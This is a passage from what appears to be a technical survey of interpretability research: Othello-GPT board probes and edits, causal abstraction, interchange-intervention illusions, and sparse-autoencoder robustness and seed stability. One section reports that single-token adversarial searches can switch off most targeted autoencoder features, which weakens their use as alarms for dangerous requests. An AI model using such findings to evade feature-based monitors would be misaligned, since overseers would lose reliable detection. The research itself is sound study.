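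A smoke alarm shows how changing a feature can change the output even when the feature doesn't depend on the target. The target is smoke, the feature is the state of the alarm's sensor circuit, and the output is the siren. Pressing the test button changes the circuit and sounds the siren, even if someone has taped over the sensor so that no smoke can get in.

| | The output depends on the feature | The output does not depend on the feature |
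|---|---|---|
| **The feature depends on the target** | A working alarm. In a network: a feature that changes when a disc on a game board does, and that alters the predicted moves | An alarm with its siren disconnected. In a network: an accurate record of the board that no later layer uses |
| **The feature does not depend on the target** | An alarm with tape over the sensor. In a network: a feature that responds to a square's name and not to the disc on it, but still alters the moves | An alarm with both faults. In a network: a feature unrelated to the disc that no later layer uses |

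Editing an activation can show whether a feature affects the model's output, but not whether the feature depends on its target. It is like pressing a smoke alarm's test button, which sounds the alarm without any smoke. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, showed only that the feature affects the output. To test for that dependence, a researcher needs two inputs, or two worlds, that differ only in the target. Testing an alarm with hot smoke can't show that it detects smoke, because it might be responding to the heat.

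Li and colleagues describe world models in four stages: world, data, internal state, and output. The first dependence runs from the world through the data to the internal state, and the second runs from the internal state to the output. Researchers control both the world and the data when they study a board game, but only the data when they study a model's text about a bridge.

### A network trained on lists of moves

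In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares some distance away.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens names a square, such as C4. Nothing in the input describes the board, the colours of the discs or the rules. The researchers collected about 140,000 championship games and generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, then trained a separate copy of the network on each set.

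In games outside the training data, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

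The random games help with the first dependence. In expert play, the state of a square correlates with the overall strategy, so a feature that seemed to track the square might be tracking the strategy. Random moves remove most of these correlations, but those that follow from the rules remain.

The next step was to train probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry that a powerful probe may be computing the board itself. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this, since the same kind of probe couldn't compute the board from that network's activations. But training might only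 have put the moves into a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

### Changing one square

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited it, one square at a time:

1. They run part of a game through the network and let the probe read the board, B.
2. They choose one square and change its disc. The new board, B′, is otherwise the same.
3. They adjust the activations x at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe reads B′.
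4. They let the next layer run. It partly restores the original disc, so they repeat the edit there and at every layer after it.
5. They compare the network's predicted moves with the moves that are legal on B′.

Each small step in the third stage is

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step.

If B′ allows N legal moves, the researchers take the network's N most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They then tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because such boards can't have come up in training, and the rules still determine which moves are legal on them.

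They also edited the network's internal representation of each square in turn and measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the network's top-ranked move. In the copy trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If the edits merely disrupted the network, the large effects would not be concentrated on those squares. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

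All this is evidence that the output depended on the feature, but the evidence that the feature depended on the disc was still the accuracy of the probes.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then read up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. Editing also became simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, d, to the activations at each layer:

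x′ = x + αd

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The new labels also change what the feature is said to track. A disc on C4 that stays black for ten moves alternates between "mine" and "yours", so the feature changes at every move and "black disc on C4" is the wrong name for it. Yet the earlier edits, which treated the discs as black or white, had worked about equally well. In any single position, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning it from one player's disc into the other's, so editing can't show which of the two the feature tracks. That requires comparing positions with different players to move. Nanda and colleagues see the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

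One of their experiments does change the input and observe the feature. They took 4,569 partial games that included a certain move, such as A4, and replaced it with another move that kept the game legal. They then measured how strongly each first-layer attention head (a component that carries information from one token to another) indicated that A4 was empty. The heads' signals changed, but the replacement had changed both the board and the list of moves. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name appears in that list, so the feature could be tracking the name instead of the square. By the 2025 definition of a learned world model, the network hasn't learned which squares are empty, because a linear function of the moves already gives the answer. The colour of a disc is a better test because it can depend on every move after the disc is placed.

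Researchers can also separate the effect of the board from that of the moves by comparing different openings that lead to the same position. A network that tracks the board should treat these openings alike from then on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applied this test to both copies of Othello-GPT. The copy trained on random games passed, but the copy trained on championship games treated most pairs of such openings differently. When the researchers forced the networks to make moves they had not chosen, the random-games copy still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship copy failed immediately. A network can therefore predict a legal move about 95% of the time and still respond partly to the sequence of moves that produced the board.

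### More than one route to the output

Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board before the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, however, it often works out the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. The researchers suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still works in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

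Together, these results show that editing a feature can establish that it can control the output, but not that the unedited network relies on it, since the network may reach the same output another way. Similarly, if a smoke alarm is wired to two sensors, pressing either test button will sound it, but this doesn't tell you which sensor set it off last night.

Nanda and colleagues had to change several layers before the predictions changed, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that the next layer reversed their change to a disc. So it is often false that the output would have been different if a feature in a single layer had been different. The output depends on a group of features across layers, and researchers who name only one of them leave out part of what they edited.

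Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the neurons that use the state of the board to work out legal moves. They fitted a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the board state. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. A typical rule is that a certain square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the first square a legal move.

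To test the rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that matched the first. They compared positions where only the first pattern made the move legal with positions where only the second did. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind of position and 0.76% of the second. The effect is specific but small in absolute terms, and they conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

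Lin and colleagues found that one neuron helps set the board features by following a rule. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on whose discs occupied the squares, so on its own it would sometimes record a flip that didn't happen. The network's record of a disc may therefore depend on things that usually accompany a flip, with other rules correcting most of the errors. To find cases where the feature doesn't match the disc, a researcher could search for positions in which several of these rules fail together.

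The basic result has held up in other networks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal states to the board without supervision, and similar board features across the models.

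### The same moves on two boards

In all these experiments the moves fully determine the board, so the board can't change unless the input does. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) removes that restriction by introducing games with different rules. In one, NoMidFlip, the legal moves follow the same rule as in Othello, but only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The same list of moves is often legal in both games and leaves a different board in each.

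This comes as close as possible to changing the target alone, because the world differs while the data stay the same. But a trained network's activations depend only on its input, so every feature is in the same state whichever game the players had in mind, and for these lists of moves the features can't depend on the actual board.

A network trained on both games handles this by representing both possibilities. Probes could recover information about both boards and the probability of each game. After a move possible only in Othello, the probability of the other game fell to zero, most reliably in layers 5 and 6 of 8. The board features therefore depend on the board only as far as the moves reveal it. This seems to limit tracking without ruling it out, as with people who have only read about the Golden Gate Bridge.

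Chawla and colleagues found that, in this network, directions fitted to one game's boards worked nearly as well for editing the other game's boards. They take this as evidence that the network uses one shared representation of the board. It also makes the edits harder to interpret, because a successful edit can't show which game's rules define the feature's target.

The researchers then changed the network's estimate of whether it was playing Othello or NoMidFlip. Adding a "NoMidFlip" direction at layer 5 produced more moves that fit that game, but hardly changed the NoMidFlip board that probes could decode. They also steered a small circuit of three components and measured Othello's share of the probability on moves that were legal in only one of the games. This share rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards Othello and fell to 0.01 when they steered away. Steering a similar component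 as a control had no effect. So the predicted moves can change as though the board were different, while the board features stay almost the same.

### Causal abstraction on a small circuit

Editing one square at a time tests one feature at a time. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for the claim that a network carries out a whole algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a circuit that compares two pairs of bits. Call the inputs A₁ to A₄. The circuit computes

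- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

A small neural network, adapted from theirs, gives the same answers. Its first layer has four neurons:

H₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂), H₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁)
H₃ = max(0, A₃ − A₄), H₄ = max(0, A₄ − A₃)

Let p = H₁ + H₂, which is 1 when the first pair differs, and q = H₃ + H₄, which is 1 when the second pair differs. Later layers compute

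Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network's answer is 1 if Y is 0. The hypothesis is that H₁ and H₂ together play the part of B₁, with B₁ = 1 when they are equal, and that H₃ and H₄ do the same for B₂.

An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis by moving a value from one run to another:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (0, 0, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is 0. The neurons are at (0, 0, 0, 1).
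2. Run it on a source input, say (1, 0, 1, 1). Now only the second pair matches, so the answer is again 0. The neurons are at (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. Work out what the circuit would do if B₁ came from the source and everything else from the base. B₁ and B₂ would both be 0, so C would be 1.
4. Run the network on the base input again, but copy H₁ and H₂ from the source run. The neurons are now at (1, 0, 0, 1), so p and q are both 1, Y is 0 and the answer is 1, as predicted.

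The network gave the answer 0 on both inputs, so it can't have produced the 1 by copying either answer. A wrong hypothesis usually fails this test. If the researcher had guessed that H₂ and H₃ carried B₁, copying their values would have left the answer at 0, since both are 0 in both runs.

The researcher repeats the test with every pair of inputs, or a large sample, and reports how often the network's answer matches the circuit's. Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as

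τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The map τ translates the states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. You should get the same result whether you intervene on the network and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

An interchange intervention copies values from a run on a real input, unlike clamping an activation at ten times its maximum. It therefore also tests something about where a feature gets its value. In this example, it shows that the state produced by mismatched inputs has the effects a mismatch should have. But here the feature has nothing to track beyond the inputs. When a model reads about a bridge, the same procedure can show how the output depends on the text, but not whether the feature depends on the bridge itself.

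### Edits through dormant pathways

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues pointed out that an edit can produce the right output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Three neurons are enough to show how. Suppose u is 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Neuron v is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. Neuron w also follows the target, and it does all the work:

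output = w + 2v

A researcher now tests a direction that weights u and v equally. The pair (u, v) is (1, 0) when the target is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. Copying the component along this direction from the target-present run to the target-absent run sets both neurons to ½. The output rises from 0 to 1, its value when the target is present, so the direction seems to carry information about the target to the output.

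The edit used u, which follows the target, to activate v, which affects the output, without changing w. This does not happen when the network runs normally. Copying u alone does not change the output because no later layer reads u, and copying v alone does not change it because v is 0 in both runs.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions by this definition. A network may spread one variable over several neurons, and some components of the resulting direction may seem to have no effect on their own. Testing the components both separately and together is a sensible precaution, but one failure does not prove an illusion.

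The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem than many other edits. The problem is most likely when a researcher searches for whatever direction produces the right output, because that search will include v if v helps produce it. Nanda and colleagues chose directions from which the board state could be decoded, without looking at the output. In the example, v never varies, so putting weight on it would not help a probe predict the target.

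### Mappings that fit anything

Causal abstraction also depends on the choice of τ. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs, then copies D₂ to its output. No separate part of the circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but you can define one by comparing D₁ with D₂, since the second pair matches exactly when they are equal. With this definition, and the right combined interventions on D₁ and D₂, the second circuit counts as carrying out the first one's algorithm.

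Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that almost any network can be made to match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They also reported perfect interchange scores on a language task for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Roughly, the argument is that each input usually produces a slightly different set of activations, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from them, run the algorithm on it, and report the result as the value of B₁. For an intervention, the mapping can find activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the mapping performs. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with powerful probes.

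In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states. Later arguments persuaded many philosophers that this rule was too permissive, and David Chalmers, among others, proposed that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger and colleagues accept that a looser mapping permits too many claims about representation. They think the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction.

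One practical reply is to fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on inputs of a different kind, where a mapping that amounts to a lookup table should fail. Another is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network, since a score that random weights can match is not evidence that the network learned the feature. Most researchers also limit themselves to linear mappings. The "mine" and "yours" directions do well on these last two checks. Linear probes for them classify only about 35% of the squares correctly on an untrained network, and the edit is a single addition.

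However, what counts as simple depends partly on the target. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron that follows the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron may represent distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. A rule that allows only linear mappings favours squared distance, just as it favoured "mine" over "black" for Othello, where the network demonstrably uses the resulting feature. But linearity doesn't help us choose between "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "texts about the Golden Gate Bridge".

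### Which claims an experiment supports

Joshi and colleagues work through the case of a model that refuses some requests. If changing the activations at one layer makes refusals more common, a researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result doesn't show that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it will work on new kinds of prompt. If the researcher claims that an edit would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, then even a correct claim covers only that run. They regard claims of this last kind as largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Here are the same distinctions for Othello-GPT:

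| Experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the board | The board is decodable from this layer | Whether the network uses it |
| Editing squares in 1,000 positions changes the moves | Edits here change the moves on boards like these | Whether this is the only route to the moves |
| Editing one square in one game makes the predicted moves match the new board | This edit would have produced these moves in this game | What happens in other games |

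Othello is unusual because its rules determine the legal moves for every edited board, including boards that no legal game could reach, so researchers can check the last kind of claim case by case. But even that claim is about an altered activation, and none of the three claims is about what the feature would have done if a different disc had been on the square.

Joshi and colleagues turn to research on what can be learned from data in which the world varies. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on pairs of samples that differ in some concepts. In theory it recovers the concepts that change, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that you can't tell apart by looking or weighing until you bring a magnet.

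### Cities and countries in a language model

The RAVEL benchmark uses interchange interventions on facts about real places. This is the closest substitute for changing a game board and working out the correct answer from the rules, which researchers can't do for real places. In one example, the base prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the source prompt asks the same about Tokyo. A researcher copies part of the model's internal state from the Tokyo run to the Paris run. The intervention succeeds if the model now answers "Japan" but its answers about other attributes of Paris, such as its language and continent, stay the same.

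In RAVEL, an edit that moves Paris to Japan must leave its other attributes, such as its continent, unchanged. This is a useful control because it rules out edits that simply replace Paris with Tokyo, but it also puts Paris in both Japan and Europe. Geography doesn't determine what else would be true if Paris were in Japan, whereas Othello's rules determine the legal moves even on an unreachable board. RAVEL therefore tests whether a model stores a city's country separately from its other attributes, and has no correct answer for the altered world as a whole.

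Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used this benchmark to select features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using three sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 elements each. An automated search for the smallest set of features that could transfer a city's country selected 2,828 in one autoencoder, 3,654 in another and 12,900 in the third. Divided among roughly two hundred countries, even the smallest set has more than a dozen features per country, so a single feature named "Japan" would be only a small part of what the model uses to answer.

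They then removed one feature at a time on many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They compared the autoencoder's reconstruction with and without the feature, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't affect the result. Few features had effects along a single direction, which would mean they always pushed the output the same way. Features linked to facts more often had effects confined to a few directions, while the effects of features linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, were scattered.

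Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature may be easy to interpret and affect the output without being a reliable way to steer the model. Variation in a feature's effects across prompts isn't necessarily evidence against tracking. Removing a Paris feature should make "France" less likely when the question is about countries and "Seine" less likely when it is about rivers. A feature that had the same effect on every prompt would be a feature for a word. An effect counts against a feature's name when it doesn't fit the facts about the named object, which can't be determined from the shape of the effects alone.

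Other results raise more worries about relying on edits. Arad and colleagues (2025) divide autoencoder features into input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, and output features, which have understandable effects on what it writes. This division resembles the two dependences and suggests that a feature can have one without much of the other. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their autoencoders at random values and found that these did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. If random directions can pass an editing test, passing it is weak evidence that training the autoencoder found the right units.

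Very little of this work tests the first dependence for real objects. Sofroniew and colleagues came closer than most, using near-identical scenarios about emotions. A similar test for the bridge would use pairs of passages that differ only in which bridge they describe, and check whether the feature changes between them without being edited.

Such pairs still vary only the text. To vary more of the chain, researchers could follow *MetaOthello* and train separate networks in separate worlds. For example, they could change every description of the bridge in a training set from orange to grey, then train a small model on each version. If the models differed in what they associate with the bridge, that would show that the associations depend on what people wrote. For them to depend on the bridge itself, people must also have been disposed to describe it differently if it had been different, which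 is likely for a famous landmark's colour but not for a detail few visitors notice.

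## What stress tests show about robustness

Unlike tests of dependence, robustness tests hold the target fixed and vary other conditions, such as the wording of a text or the random numbers that start a training run. The feature should keep responding to its target and should not respond to things that merely resemble it.

A feature can fail a stress test for three reasons. It may not track the target. The researcher's tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, may have divided the model's activations badly even though they contain the information. Or the model may never have learned to represent that part of the world, in which case no feature could track it. A probe on the model's own activations helps separate the first two causes, because if it still detects the target when the feature no longer activates, the tool is more likely at fault. To detect the third, researchers have to give the model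 a task it can't solve with shortcuts.

### Pictures, names and labels

Some of the best early evidence of robustness came from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described single neurons in CLIP's image-processing part. One fired for a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, either in costume or drawn. Others responded to photographs, drawings and written names of particular famous people. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in human patients in 2005, including one that responded to Halle Berry, and the impersonator case starts from a neuron of this kind.

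These neurons were less selective when tested on things closely related to their objects. The Spider-Man neuron did not distinguish the hero from the animal. A neuron for Donald Trump also fired, more weakly, for his political associates. Its strongest activations were far more selective: over 90% of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above its average were related to Trump. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also more selective at its strongest activations.

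The response to written names also made CLIP easy to fool. OpenAI's researchers photographed a Granny Smith apple, which CLIP identified correctly with 85.6% confidence. When they stuck a paper label with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP identified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

Whether this counts against CLIP's features depends on their targets. If a feature's target is an iPod in front of the camera, firing for the word "iPod" on a label is an error. If its target is the topic of iPods, the feature is right, because the picture contains the word. The mistake comes later, when the model treats the picture's topic as the object in it. Training would have rewarded a response to the topic, because the captions in CLIP's training data often repeat words that appear in the image.

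A feature that responds to a thing presented in many ways is less likely to track any one appearance or spelling, but it is harder to tell whether it tracks the thing or the topic. The bridge feature's success in six languages and on photographs does not settle which of these it tracks. A useful test would be a photograph of London's Tower Bridge with a sign reading "Golden Gate Bridge" in front of it. If the feature fired as strongly as it does for photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, "texts and pictures on the topic of the bridge" would be a better name for what it tracks.

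### One changed word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much an autoencoder's features change when someone changes a single token of the input. They used two Gemma 2 models from Google and one Llama 3 model from Meta, and recorded the features at the end of each text. To compare the original and the altered text, they took the k most active features for each and calculated the share in common:

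overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

In one of their examples, only two of the top five features survived the change, an overlap of 40%.

When a search chose the new token to disrupt the features as much as possible, their overlap with the original text's features fell to roughly 20% to 30%. A search that instead aimed to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. In the main experiment, the searches could change the state of more than 60% of the individual features they targeted, and could switch off about 90%. These included features with clear, consistent descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The searches could not switch on the features that were initially least active, probably because many of those never fire for any input.

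Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained probes directly on the models' activations to find out whether the failure came from the model or the autoencoder. Each probe was meant to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the changes, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases it did not rise. The models still represented the topic, so the failure seems to lie mainly with the autoencoder.

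However, these probes can't show that the models' activations kept the finer content. A probe for business headlines could succeed even if the new word changed which company the headline was about, in which case some features ought to change. The study assumes that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. That is often true, but replacing a single word, such as "bridge" with "racehorse", can change the meaning a lot.

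The results for ordinary rewording bear more directly on tracking. The researchers used another language model to make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. These changes still reduced the overlap in active features by about 30%, which shows that the full list of active features is a poor summary of what a text means. But they never switched off any of the most active features the researchers had selected. This supports limiting claims about the bridge feature to strong activations.

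The importance of deliberate attacks depends on how the feature is used. A company that wants to use a feature as an alarm for dangerous requests has to worry about people trying to avoid setting it off, and Li, Srinivas and colleagues doubt that unprocessed autoencoder features are suitable for this. An attack is weaker evidence against the claim that a feature tracks an object, since optical illusions fool human vision too, and we still think that people can see bridges. A researcher should state the range of inputs over which the link between feature and object holds, as with robust behaviour in Yetman's definition.

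### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If its features are units that the model uses, autoencoders that differ only in their seed should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained nine autoencoders on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Each had about 33,000 elements.

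The elements of a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair up the elements of two dictionaries. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average similarity, once using the directions that determine when a feature fires (the wᵢ in the autoencoder's formula) and once using the directions it adds to the reconstruction (the dᵢ). A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is not very demanding, since it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

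Two of these autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. In a comparison of nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many autoencoders the researchers trained.

Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more elements were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest elements for each token, than for the older design, which penalises total activation. Earlier studies of the older design had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries. The autoencoder behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature used the older design but had 34 million elements, so we can't infer from these results how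 likely the feature is to recur.

A good description of a feature is not evidence that another training run would find the same feature. One feature in the first dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model scored 0.865 at identifying which texts activated the feature, where guessing would score 0.5. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and responded to characters embedded in longer words.

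### What happens to the features that don't recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 elements, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a similar direction, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, as one would expect from smaller dictionaries and a rule that compares only the dᵢ. But few features were near the average, since many recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

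The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned a "substring" in 38.9% of cases, against 11.3% for the stable ones. So the features that vanish tend to be about fragments of words rather than recognisable topics.

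Taken together, the unstable features of one run occupy much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they aren't just noise. The runs differ in how they divide up that region. Suppose the region has three dimensions. One autoencoder might describe it with three directions at right angles, and another might use a direction at equal angles to all three. The cosine between that direction and each of the others is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it has no match, even though the first autoencoder can describe everything that lies along it by combining its three directions.

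In a case like this, a feature's failure to recur across runs counts against the autoencoder. The model contains the information, but there is no single correct way to divide it into features, and the autoencoder produces one division more or less arbitrarily. A feature from only one run could still vary with the Golden Gate Bridge in every test, much as a thermometer works even if nobody else would have built it the same way. But the researcher can't conclude that the model itself treats that feature as a unit.

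These results are less reassuring for individual objects than the average of 0.75 suggests. A particular bridge comes up far less often than a part of speech or a common topic, and Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired least often were those without partners in any other run. Features for facts about particular places can be very rare. Of the 2,828 country features that Hoang and colleagues selected in one dictionary, only 1,167 were active in at least eight usable contexts.

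### Random directions as a baseline

If a feature's good results are evidence that training found something real, features that training didn't find should do worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

One stress test used artificial activations, so that the true directions were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions came up much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder trained on these sums each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design found 3 of the 3,200.

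TopK is also the design that Paulo and Belrose found less consistent across seeds. Agreement between runs therefore does not guarantee that the features are correct, since different runs can produce the same wrong features. The artificial data was simpler than a real network's because its directions occurred independently.

The second check used real language models. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions dᵢ stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the wᵢ stayed fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each element. In the third, the dᵢ could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table gives results on Gemma-2-2B for reconstruction and for RAVEL, the benchmark that transfers facts between cities. The two columns come from different autoencoder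 designs.

| Version | Variation explained | RAVEL editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| dᵢ kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| dᵢ fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| wᵢ fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The third version also nearly matched full training on interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. In a test that used a single feature to detect a concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, completely fixed directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 in one setting.

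The most striking results come from the version that could still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any target direction, so it can turn far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the most useful direction. That is below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose require before they count two features as the same. Its wᵢ can also change freely. Editing was clearly worse when the dᵢ or the wᵢ couldn't move at all, so training does add something, but the standard scores do not show that the trained directions are the model's own.

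The dictionary in the single-feature test had 73,728 elements, enough that some will match almost any concept by chance. The same problem arises when a researcher searches a dictionary for the element that responds best to the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding one means little until it also picks out the bridge in new texts, and does so better than the best element from an equally large random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

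### Evidence that common features are stable

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of this instability is what one should expect even if models do have a fixed set of basic features. They suppose that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. A dictionary smaller than the list can't include them all. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with m elements will recover any atomic feature i that satisfies

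pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. So a small dictionary should contain common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones.

In two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 elements had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 elements. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data varies most, the match rate never exceeded 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the overlap.

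Peng and colleagues haven't refuted the results on seeds, because they varied the size and the data and did not study models that generate text. The two sets of results fit together fairly well, since both suggest that rare features often fail to recur while common ones do. The condition is hard to meet for a single bridge. The proof guarantees its feature a place only when the dictionary is so large that everything it omits is, in total, rare compared with the bridge. But the condition is only a sufficient one, and in simulations dictionaries recovered far more features than it guarantees, so a rare feature may still turn up. Researchers would have to check each rare feature individually to see whether it recurs.

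### Taxi routes in Manhattan

None of the tests so far change the model's task. A model might also predict well in familiar conditions but fail as soon as a task requires it to use the same facts in a new way. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues that compared Othello openings took its best-known example from New York taxis. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a pick-up point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One network saw the shortest routes, another saw shortest routes with some noise, and a third saw random walks through the streets.

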